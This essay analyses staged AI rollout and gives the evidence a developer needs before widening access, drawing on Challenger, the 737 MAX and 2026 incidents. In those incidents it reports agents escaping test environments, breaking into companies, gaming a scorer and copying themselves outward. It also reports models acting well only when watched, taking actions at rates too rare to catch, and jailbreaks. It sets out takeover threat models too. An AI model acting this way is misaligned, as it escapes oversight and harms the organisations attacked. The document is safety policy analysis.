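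The same record contained a warning about cold weather. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300.

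In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a similar failure in a different joint could destroy a Shuttle. But the Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It also noted, in its chapter on NASA's safety staff, that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

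An AI company can drift the same way. If its agents keep leaving their test environment and nothing bad follows, staff may start to treat this as normal. A limit set before the stage begins makes the change visible, and so does a public count of how often managers have waived it. Reviewers who don't answer to the people in charge of the launch can also help, though the next case suggests that independence is not enough.

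### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and an airline first flew it that May, according to the notes to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The model had been in service for about 17 months when a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

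Five weeks later, the FAA estimated that if Boeing left MCAS as it was, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix ready by July 2019.

If every aircraft carries the same risk throughout those 30 years, the estimate comes to about one crash per 9,500 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered roughly 240 aircraft by the first crash. At the estimated crash rate, a fleet growing steadily to that size would have had about a 98% chance of flying for 17 months without such an accident, so the clean record provided almost no evidence about the risk from MCAS.

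The same rough calculation gives about a 2% chance of another crash between December and July. But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS activated by mistake. If one in ten had done so, the chance would have been about 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

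Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019, a senior FAA official described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

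Aerospace America reports that the FAA defended itself by saying it had issued an emergency directive to pilots within days of the first crash and believed this was sufficient. The strength of that defence depends on whether the FAA's estimate already accounted for the directive. According to the House committee, the FAA expected the 15 crashes even with the directive in force. But Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) describes a forecast of 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody made any improvements after the first crash. If so, the FAA could have believed, without contradicting its forecast, that the directive removed most of the danger.

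The committee's majority staff wrote its report and were highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had broadly followed its own risk assessment process after the accidents, according to HSToday. If so, the process itself was inadequate. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* says that a National Academy of Sciences review made 13 recommendations and criticised, among other things, FAA staff's insufficient training and expertise.

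In this case, an independent regulator calculated the risk and still did not stop the flights. An estimate protects people only if someone has decided in advance what result would ground the aircraft. A developer that forecasts the harm from a known fault when deciding whether to move to the next stage needs the same kind of rule. It also needs to know how much the forecast would change if its most doubtful assumption were wrong.

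### Records that only survivors keep

Feynman described another way records can look too good. One rule for certifying a rocket engine for a given running time required two sample engines to have each run twice that long without failing. The natural choices are the engines that have run longest. Feynman objected that if several others failed early, the two survivors show only that some engines last longer than others.

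Researchers could make the same mistake with AI companies. Suppose 20 companies release similar systems, four suffer accidents that put them out of business, and a researcher surveys the 16 that remain. All 16 have clean records, although the accident rate was 20%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by listing every company at the start and finding out what happened to each one.

No such list would help with a catastrophe that killed everybody. Whatever the risk was, only people who avoided the catastrophe can look back on the record. Suppose the annual chance of such a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After ten years without one, an ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to 26%, because survival was less likely at that rate. Someone who gives full weight to survivorship would leave it at 50%, because any observer would find a clean record at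 either rate.

Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. Those who favour the ordinary one reply that we might not have survived, so our survival is evidence like any other. A developer doesn't have to settle the question, because even on the ordinary calculation, a clean record of a few months is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

A catastrophe that leaves survivors can still distort the record, though less severely, by destroying the logs or killing the people who understood what had happened. Near misses are valuable because somebody is left to report them.

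### When trivial alarms mislead

A noisy stage can mislead as well. Suppose one model produces 200 alarms in a month, of which one is serious, and another produces 20, of which three are serious. A developer that only counts alarms will prefer the second model. A developer might also withdraw a safe system because a new filter reacts to harmless code, and leave its customers with an older system that has worse safeguards.

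Staff can also miss a serious alarm among many trivial ones. If a stage produces 1,000 alarms, 998 of them with harmless causes, and staff judge the stage from a random sample of 50, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two serious alarms. If every alarm in their sample is harmless, they may well turn down the filter's sensitivity.

Staff can do much better if they group the alarms by cause and examine some from every group, starting with those that could lead to the worst outcome. If the 1,000 alarms fall into a dozen groups and the two serious ones form a group of their own, staff will find them after reading a few dozen alarms. This fails if the serious alarms look just like harmless ones, as may have happened during OpenAI's hacking tests.

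## Do lessons from one stage carry over to a more capable model?

Developers replace their models every few months, so much of what they learn from a rollout concerns a model they will soon retire. Under the formal conditions for reusing past evidence, the count of uses without incident restarts with each new model. But staff who have watched one model in use also know more about how people misuse AI and how long an alert takes to reach somebody who can act on it. Both sides of the dispute agree that such knowledge helps with the next model, but they disagree about whether it is enough when that model could cause a catastrophe.

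### The case for learning from the current model

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at every mental task, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, developers could use today's weaker systems only to rehearse for it. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because a developer can release one system, see how it fails and how people misuse it, and build better safeguards for the next.

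OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. In that case, it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the model developed without releasing the model itself.

The company attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had pointed out that the release was itself incremental, also denied that any of the caution rested on this belief. If he is right, someone can expect gradual progress and still want to be very careful at each step.

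Nolan also quotes Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who thinks the approach works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into a period when people survive their failures and can learn from them, and a later one when a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if it preferred to. They argue that developers have to make the superintelligence safe using only what they learned in the first period, because a serious failure in the second would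 leave nobody to learn from it.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith ties the "first critical try" to the first moment, if it ever comes, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone could make a colleague the mock dictator of a small town and watch whether he abuses the position, but the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. They also consider tricking a weaker AI into believing it could take over. That tests only an AI that is easy to fool, whereas an AI that had built a real weapon or escape route would understand its situation much better.

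Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where he denies ever claiming that earlier systems teach nothing. His example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The mission would have failed sooner without NASA's experience from earlier probes and its knowledge of the relevant physics, but NASA still hadn't learned enough to save it.

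Another of his cases illustrates a risk in a developer's plan to withdraw or repair a model that goes wrong. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another correction. Developers use access controls and monitoring to correct an AI system, so a failure that disabled them would be just as hard to undo.

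These examples show that a well-tested project can fail for a new reason, but not how likely an AI is to do so. Viking 1 had worked for six years before that update. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers who succeed on the first try rely on strong theories of how their machines work, and that AI researchers have no such theories. A review in Lawfare calls their book's central thesis unproven, partly because they don't settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

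That period matters most to their critics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, expects experiments and trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about what works. Another researcher, Sam Marks, argues that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve. One commenter calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much knowledge transfers, and says that Yudkowsky's post doesn't specify the amount. That seems right, and historical analogies are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

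Another reader points out that an AI attempting a takeover would also be trying for the first time, so it might fail for reasons it hadn't foreseen. A model that expected its developer to replace it soon might try even with only a 10% chance of success, and the likely failure would warn people. But this helps only if the attempt comes from a model too weak to succeed reliably, and if people notice it and respond well.

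### A model that acts differently when the stakes change

The earlier calculations of how much a clean record reduces risk assumed that a hidden fault is equally likely to cause an accident on every use. A capable model could break that assumption even if its software doesn't change.

Suppose a model would seize control of its developer's computers only if it judged that it would succeed, and no stage so far has given it such an opportunity. It is certain to pass those stages, as a safe model would be, so no number of clean uses can reduce the prior doubt *d*. If the next stage provides the opportunity, the risk is the full *d*. If the fault instead occurred at a constant rate, the risk in a stage with as many uses as all earlier stages combined would be at most *d*/4.

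The model might also respond to scrutiny, even without a plan to do so. If somebody usually checked its work while it was learning its habits, it may be careful only when it expects a check. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all conventional tests as tests, so a recent model can often tell when it is being tested. A model can also become more careful when it believes the stakes are real. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 stopped attacking only once the evidence that its targets were real was unambiguous.

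Random sampling can also fail to catch a model that misbehaves deliberately but rarely. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some current models can, when instructed, take a chosen action so rarely that limited testing would probably miss it. This is not evidence that the models are inclined to evade tests.

### Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman

Some people accept gradual release for now but doubt it will keep working. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agrees that releasing models helps on balance at present, given proper precautions, but he thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on progress being smooth. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an early reasoning model, among the releases that plausibly made new things possible all at once.

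He worries most about jumps in capability that are still to come. At some point, safety methods may stop working and failures may become far more dangerous. He thinks these changes are quite likely to happen together, because greater capability can cause both. He concludes that gradual release can be great if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

He also doubts that OpenAI's layers of safeguards would fail independently in such a case. If safety training fails in a very capable model, the skills that get it past one of the remaining layers would mostly get it past the others. He lists four of these layers and would count them together as at most one extra chance. He expects layered safeguards to do better against misuse and non-malicious errors.

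Considering only misuse, Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, sees little need for staged release when each new model is only slightly better than the last. He thinks it becomes more important once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. He also thinks a company would not need staged release if it did everything else well, from finding dangerous abilities before release to detecting misuse afterwards, but his impression was that no company did all of this very well.

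Stein-Perlman wrote before models had shown warning signs of dangerous abilities. By his reasoning, staged rollout should matter more now that state-linked scientists are using AI for work on viruses and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company.

He tentatively proposes releasing a frontier model at first without fine-tuning (further training by the customer) or powerful scaffolding, or giving those only to trusted users and to groups small enough to watch closely. A reader objected that users normally build their own scaffolds, so a developer would struggle to enforce the limit on scaffolding.

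### Would the danger show itself in time?

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the dangerous property grows gradually and becomes visible while people can still survive a failure. These conditions are independent, since a property may grow gradually but stay hidden, or be easy to see but appear all at once.

A model's success rate on a task can jump suddenly even when its skills improve smoothly. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, and a model must get them all right without help. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 tries. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. A developer that tested only the whole task would see almost no success until the model was seriously dangerous. Testing each step would reveal the improvement earlier, provided the developer knew what the steps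 were.

Developers also need enough time to respond. Yudkowsky compares them to the French in 1940, who could not have rebuilt their border fortifications between the arrival of one German battalion and the next. Suppose a warning sign appears two models before the dangerous one. If a new model arrives every four months, the developer has eight months to respond. If AI speeds up research until a new model arrives every month, the developer has two months. OpenAI took about that long to recognise what its agents were doing before and during the Hugging Face intrusion.

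Several observations would help to settle the dispute:

| What to measure | Result that favours carrying lessons over | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind of bad behaviour occurs | Forecasts from the old model hold for the new one | A new kind is common in the new model and absent from the old |
| Repairs | A repair developed on one model also works on the next | Developers have to start again with each model |
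| Monitoring | Staff catch the same share of seeded tests | The share falls as models become more capable |
| Behaviour under different stakes | The model acts the same way when it believes its power is real | It behaves well only when it expects a check |

The evidence so far is mixed. By replaying old conversations, OpenAI correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in forbidden content. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's existing tests didn't capture how persistent its long-running internal model was.

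Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on these problems, *An Alien Mind*, in September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, he considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it acts more as people intend. His assessment favours the optimists, but he also says that safety is falling behind capability and that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective, partly because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports his warning that current methods can produce good behaviour in familiar conditions without guaranteeing it in new ones.

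The bottom row of the table is the one Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, and it is the hardest to test. A developer can vary what a model believes about its situation, but can't give it real power over everyone to see what it does.

### Methods carry over better than clean records

A developer moving to a new model can reuse its tests, its monitoring and its rules for stopping a run, and check whether they still work. It can't recheck a record without incidents, because that record describes what a different model did.

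Suppose a long period of safe use has brought the doubt about an old model down to 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that the new model differs in some way that matters, and if it does, the doubt about it is 5%. The doubt about the new model is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If a much longer record had reduced the doubt about the old model to 0.01%, the result would still be 0.51%. If testing the new model for an important difference halved the chance of one, the result would instead be about 0.35%.

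Some methods depend less on the model than others. A rule that lets the on-call engineer stop any run works with every model, as long as the engineer is still able to. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. A developer should therefore repeat its seeded tests with each new model. If detection has fallen from 95% to 70%, staff will miss about 18 of 59 tests instead of about 3.

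Lessons from a model's failures carry over to later models better than lessons from its successes. If one model escaped through a software server, the developer should check every later model's access to that server. But the successor to a model that never escaped may still find a way out.

### What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 support the optimists on one point. Agents left their test environments, attacked real organisations and tried to fool a scorer while people could still stop them, investigate and make repairs. Anyone who expected dangerous behaviour to stay hidden until nobody could stop it should be somewhat surprised.

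Yudkowsky and Soares did expect some warnings, though. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, they argue that these will come from weaker systems and will probably be ambiguous, so people will find reasons to dismiss them. They contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire and later landed six crews on the Moon. They say AI companies retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. That largely describes how OpenAI repaired its long-running model, which it trained to remember instructions and gave a better monitor.

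Those repairs came too late or reached too few people to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had apparently already learned from the long-running model that a persistent agent looks for ways around its restrictions. In July, other OpenAI agents did so on a much larger scale. A lesson can't carry over to a more capable model until the people running the other models have learned it.

These incidents show what agents do when they have a chance to break into a company. None of the agents could have overpowered humanity, so the incidents don't test the claim about a first critical try.

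The pauses show that a developer can stop work when it is worried. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. But a pause only gives a developer time to make repairs. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause alone can't show whether the repairs work on that model.

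OpenAI's position has changed as well. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans* quotes Pachocki's view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. OpenAI would benefit if such rules also slowed its competitors, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with relying on each release to make the next one safe.

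## What should have to be shown before access is widened?

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each restricted or postponed the release of a powerful model. The companies usually announce who will get a model first, and sometimes how long a stage will last, but they are less precise about what evidence would end that stage.

### Which criteria have developers published?

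In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. Staff train and test the model in sealed environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. A model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model reaches internal use, OpenAI lets employees connect it to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Few users are added at this step, but the model gets many more permissions. OpenAI also relies much less on isolation, which staff can test directly, and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour. The requirements for this step should probably be at least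 as strict as those for public release.

OpenAI's published criteria mostly concern what a model can do. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A system has Critical capability if it could open entirely new routes to such harm, and it needs these safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds more concrete tiers. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with only basic technical training enough help to make a known weapon.

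An outside expert could test whether a model belongs in that tier, but whether the safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The criteria are also changing. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Outsiders can learn even less from restricted releases. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to government-approved customers (Washenko, 2026). Google also specified who would get Gemini 4 Argon first, AFP reported in September. But naming the first group does not commit a company to producing any particular evidence before it admits the next.

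On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report on Scripps News. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The length of the wait is public and easy to check, but a fixed wait requires no particular test result. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. That condition depends on evidence, but Anthropic judges its own progress.

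### What does the law require after release?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act both place legal duties on developers after release. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU law.

Under SB 53, as signed in September 2025, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Under the Code, developers should keep monitoring their models and send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

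These deadlines would have helped in only some of the cases described earlier. OpenAI took about 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, nearly twice as long as SB 53 allows for a critical incident. But the breach probably wasn't a critical incident under SB 53, because most of those involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law does include one kind of precursor, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

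The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that misses incidents doesn't have to report them. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a separate check on whether the developer would find them.

OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. If it published those conditions with each model, outsiders could watch for them. But OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet baseline legal requirements, and sets out its own approach in the Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries about a similar split at Anthropic, where one document could satisfy the law while another guided the real decisions.

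### Who checks the evidence?

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the evaluators' job as checking that a company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this.

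In November, OpenAI named four organisations as its first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a wider study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
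| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these tasks would make good conditions for widening access. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that no model has tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use, which a single confirmed case would refute. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

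Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired after he worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

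The missing access matters for judging how staff respond to warnings. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, an internal team knew that agents were leaving one another notes, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't. Staff conversations might reveal a failure like that, but an assessor who saw only the models, the tests and the flagged behaviour could easily miss it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

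Mowshowitz welcomes the four studies but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Somebody needs to check this before access is widened.

### A worked example of a gate

The gate below is an example, and its numbers are a starting point for debate. Suppose 1,000 vetted users have each started 20 runs a day with a coding agent for 90 days, for a total of 1.8 million runs. The developer now wants to admit 100,000 users, who would start 2 million runs a day at the same rate. The new stage would exceed the old stage's total in less than a day.

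| Requirement | In this example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions listed, with indicators | Users approve fewer than 5% of requests within two seconds; no run reaches an address outside the permitted list | The safety case describes conditions that don't exist |
| Seeded tests passed | Staff stop all 59 imitation events within an hour, including 29 at nights or weekends | Staff see an alert but let the run continue |
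| Minimum duration | 90 days, followed by a new search of all the logs | Staff discover an incident only after opening the next stage |
| No major change | A new model, a new tool or longer runs restart the 90 days | The record describes a different system |
| Investigations closed | Somebody outside the product team has confirmed the cause and repair of every serious incident | Work resumes while the fault is still there |
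| Stopping rule written in advance | If a run enters a system outside the list, the on-call engineer stops all runs | Managers get used to warnings and waive them |
| Limit on the worst harm | All the agents together can spend at most $1 million a day, and none can reach laboratory or industrial equipment | A fault gets past every other check |

The developer should have to meet all seven requirements. Neither excellent monitoring nor a long stage makes up for an unexplained incident or a missing limit on harm.

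The list of assumptions has to cover the next stage as well as the last one. In the first stage, the developer knew who its 1,000 users were. It can't vet 100,000 people as carefully, so any part of the safety case that relied on vetting will no longer hold. For the last month of the first stage, the developer could admit 200 ordinary customers, with fewer permissions, to see which indicators change. That would reveal common differences, such as careless approvals, but 200 people are far too few to reveal rare attackers.

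The standard for seeded tests is harder to meet than it looks, because a developer that stops 98% of such events has only a 30% chance of stopping all 59. A developer that misses one will be tempted to start again and report only the successful series, which would let a weaker system pass by luck. The rule should therefore count every test during the stage. One miss in 93 tests is as good evidence as no misses in 59, and a developer that stops 98% of events has a 44% chance of missing no more than one in 93.

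Ninety days is too short for most slow harm to appear, but it is meant to give staff time to find incidents and watch how users' habits change. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the Medicare breach, so a similar breach in the last month of this stage could easily go unnoticed until after the gate. The new search of the logs reduces that risk.

Restarting the clock after every change would discourage repairs, because a developer that found a fault on day 80 would have to choose between fixing it and opening the next stage on time. The example therefore lets the developer block requests or remove permissions without restarting, provided it repeats the seeded tests afterwards. The GPT-4o update is a reason to be careful with this exception, because several changes that each looked beneficial made the model sycophantic when combined.

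Before an investigation is closed, there should be evidence that the problem has been fixed. NASA had recorded the O-ring problem as closed before Challenger's last flight. After its repairs in July, OpenAI restarted its agents, and they were back on the internet within hours. An outside reviewer who tried to repeat the agents' original route, and then looked for others, might have found that the repairs weren't enough.

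For a single-event risk, the requirement in the last row matters most. If the next stage also lasts 90 days, it will have 100 times the exposure of the first. By the earlier formula, a clean first stage then reduces the worst-case risk only from the prior doubt *d* to about 0.95*d*. Meeting the other requirements may lower *d*, but nobody can say by how much.

A limit also has to apply to all users together. If each agent could spend $1,000, a fault affecting every agent would cost up to $1 million in the first stage and $100 million in the second, even with the same allowance per agent. In the example, the total stays at $1 million a day, so either each user gets less or the service stops once the total is spent.

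Spending limits can't prevent the harm a user could do after learning how to make a pathogen more infectious. For that risk, the developer has to withhold the relevant help from everyone except users whose identity and work it has checked. It also has to test this restriction as seriously as it tests the agent's isolation.

### Can the developer take access back?

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) use the title phrase for the measures a developer can take once a released model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They recommend that developers decide in advance what will trigger these measures and who has the authority to take them, and that they arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model.

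In one hypothetical case, a company raises the hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and people use them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and other critical customers. It can do this quickly because it has a plan for this kind of incident and approved those customers in advance.

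OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its long-running internal model. In July, the company wrote that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so a developer also needs to be able to pause or withdraw access.

Deciding to stop a system usually takes longer than stopping it, so a faster switch helps little if the person on call has to find a manager first. On 19 July, OpenAI staff took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from models in its research environment within 35 seconds of an order. In the worked example, users would start about 800 runs in 35 seconds and about 460,000 in five and a half hours.

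### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known software weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

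The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5, and the restricted model Mythos 5, from everyone. Customers could still use its older models. O'Brien and colleagues describe both blocking particular users and shutting a model down as corrections. The government had in effect asked for the first, but Anthropic had to do the second because it hadn't built a tool to block only the users the order covered.

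Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had also got the model to write code that demonstrated one weakness. Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a filter that sends suspicious requests to an older model. It claims the filter blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and attackers will look for others.

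The case shows that a company can withdraw a very widely used model at short notice. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe could be stopped this way, because the government had to order the withdrawal and the demonstrated harm was small. The suspension also could not take back anything users had learned in the first three days.

Nobody seems to have agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall. On 10 June, Amodei called for governments to require that the release of unsafe models be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, as quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*. These positions are compatible, since Amodei wanted recalls to be based on tests against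 a high standard. A stopping rule written before the release could have distinguished a jailbreak that finds known weaknesses from one that unlocks the model's most dangerous abilities.

### What nobody can take back

Some steps of a rollout can't be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their proposals because a developer can't enforce most restrictions once the weights are public. The same is true if the weights are stolen. An agent with internet access might also copy itself elsewhere or leave software on other people's machines, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

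Publishing a model's weights opens every later stage of the rollout at once, to any number of users, with whatever tools they add. The evidence for publishing has to cover all of those uses, including uses that rely on scaffolds nobody has written yet. A developer that keeps control of a model can start with weaker evidence, but only if it has limited the harm that could occur before anyone responds.

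### What does a strict gate cost?

Delay is the most obvious drawback. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model arrives every four months, a 90-day stage takes up most of the time before its successor appears. But Amodei says the delay also helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total doesn't show how many were serious, but with that many to find, Anthropic was probably right to look before training a stronger model.

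Defenders can also lose tools they need. After Fable 5 returned, developers complained that the new filter blocked ordinary programming. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the testing group BridgeMind saw the model's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak involved routine defensive work. If attackers can find the same weaknesses with another company's model, blocking defenders may make computer systems less safe.

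Restricted access is also unequal. After the suspension, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a limited number of vetted American organisations in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A hospital in another country may face the same attackers without the same help. A government that approves the first customers also has considerable influence over who benefits. Publishing the admission criteria and allowing appeals would reduce this problem, but vetting applicants abroad takes time, and attackers may lie on their applications.

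A developer might reasonably object that nobody can justify the exact numbers in a gate like the one above. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks AI risk management could easily take decades to mature, and that companies should meanwhile adopt imperfect rules and keep revising them. This is a good argument for adopting a rough gate now. Revision is less reliable for limits on catastrophic harm, because the mistake that shows a rule needs revising could be the catastrophe itself. A developer can therefore experiment with the 5% threshold for quick approvals, but should start with a strict limit on what the agents can reach.

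### Should a stage begin at all if the risk is unacceptable?

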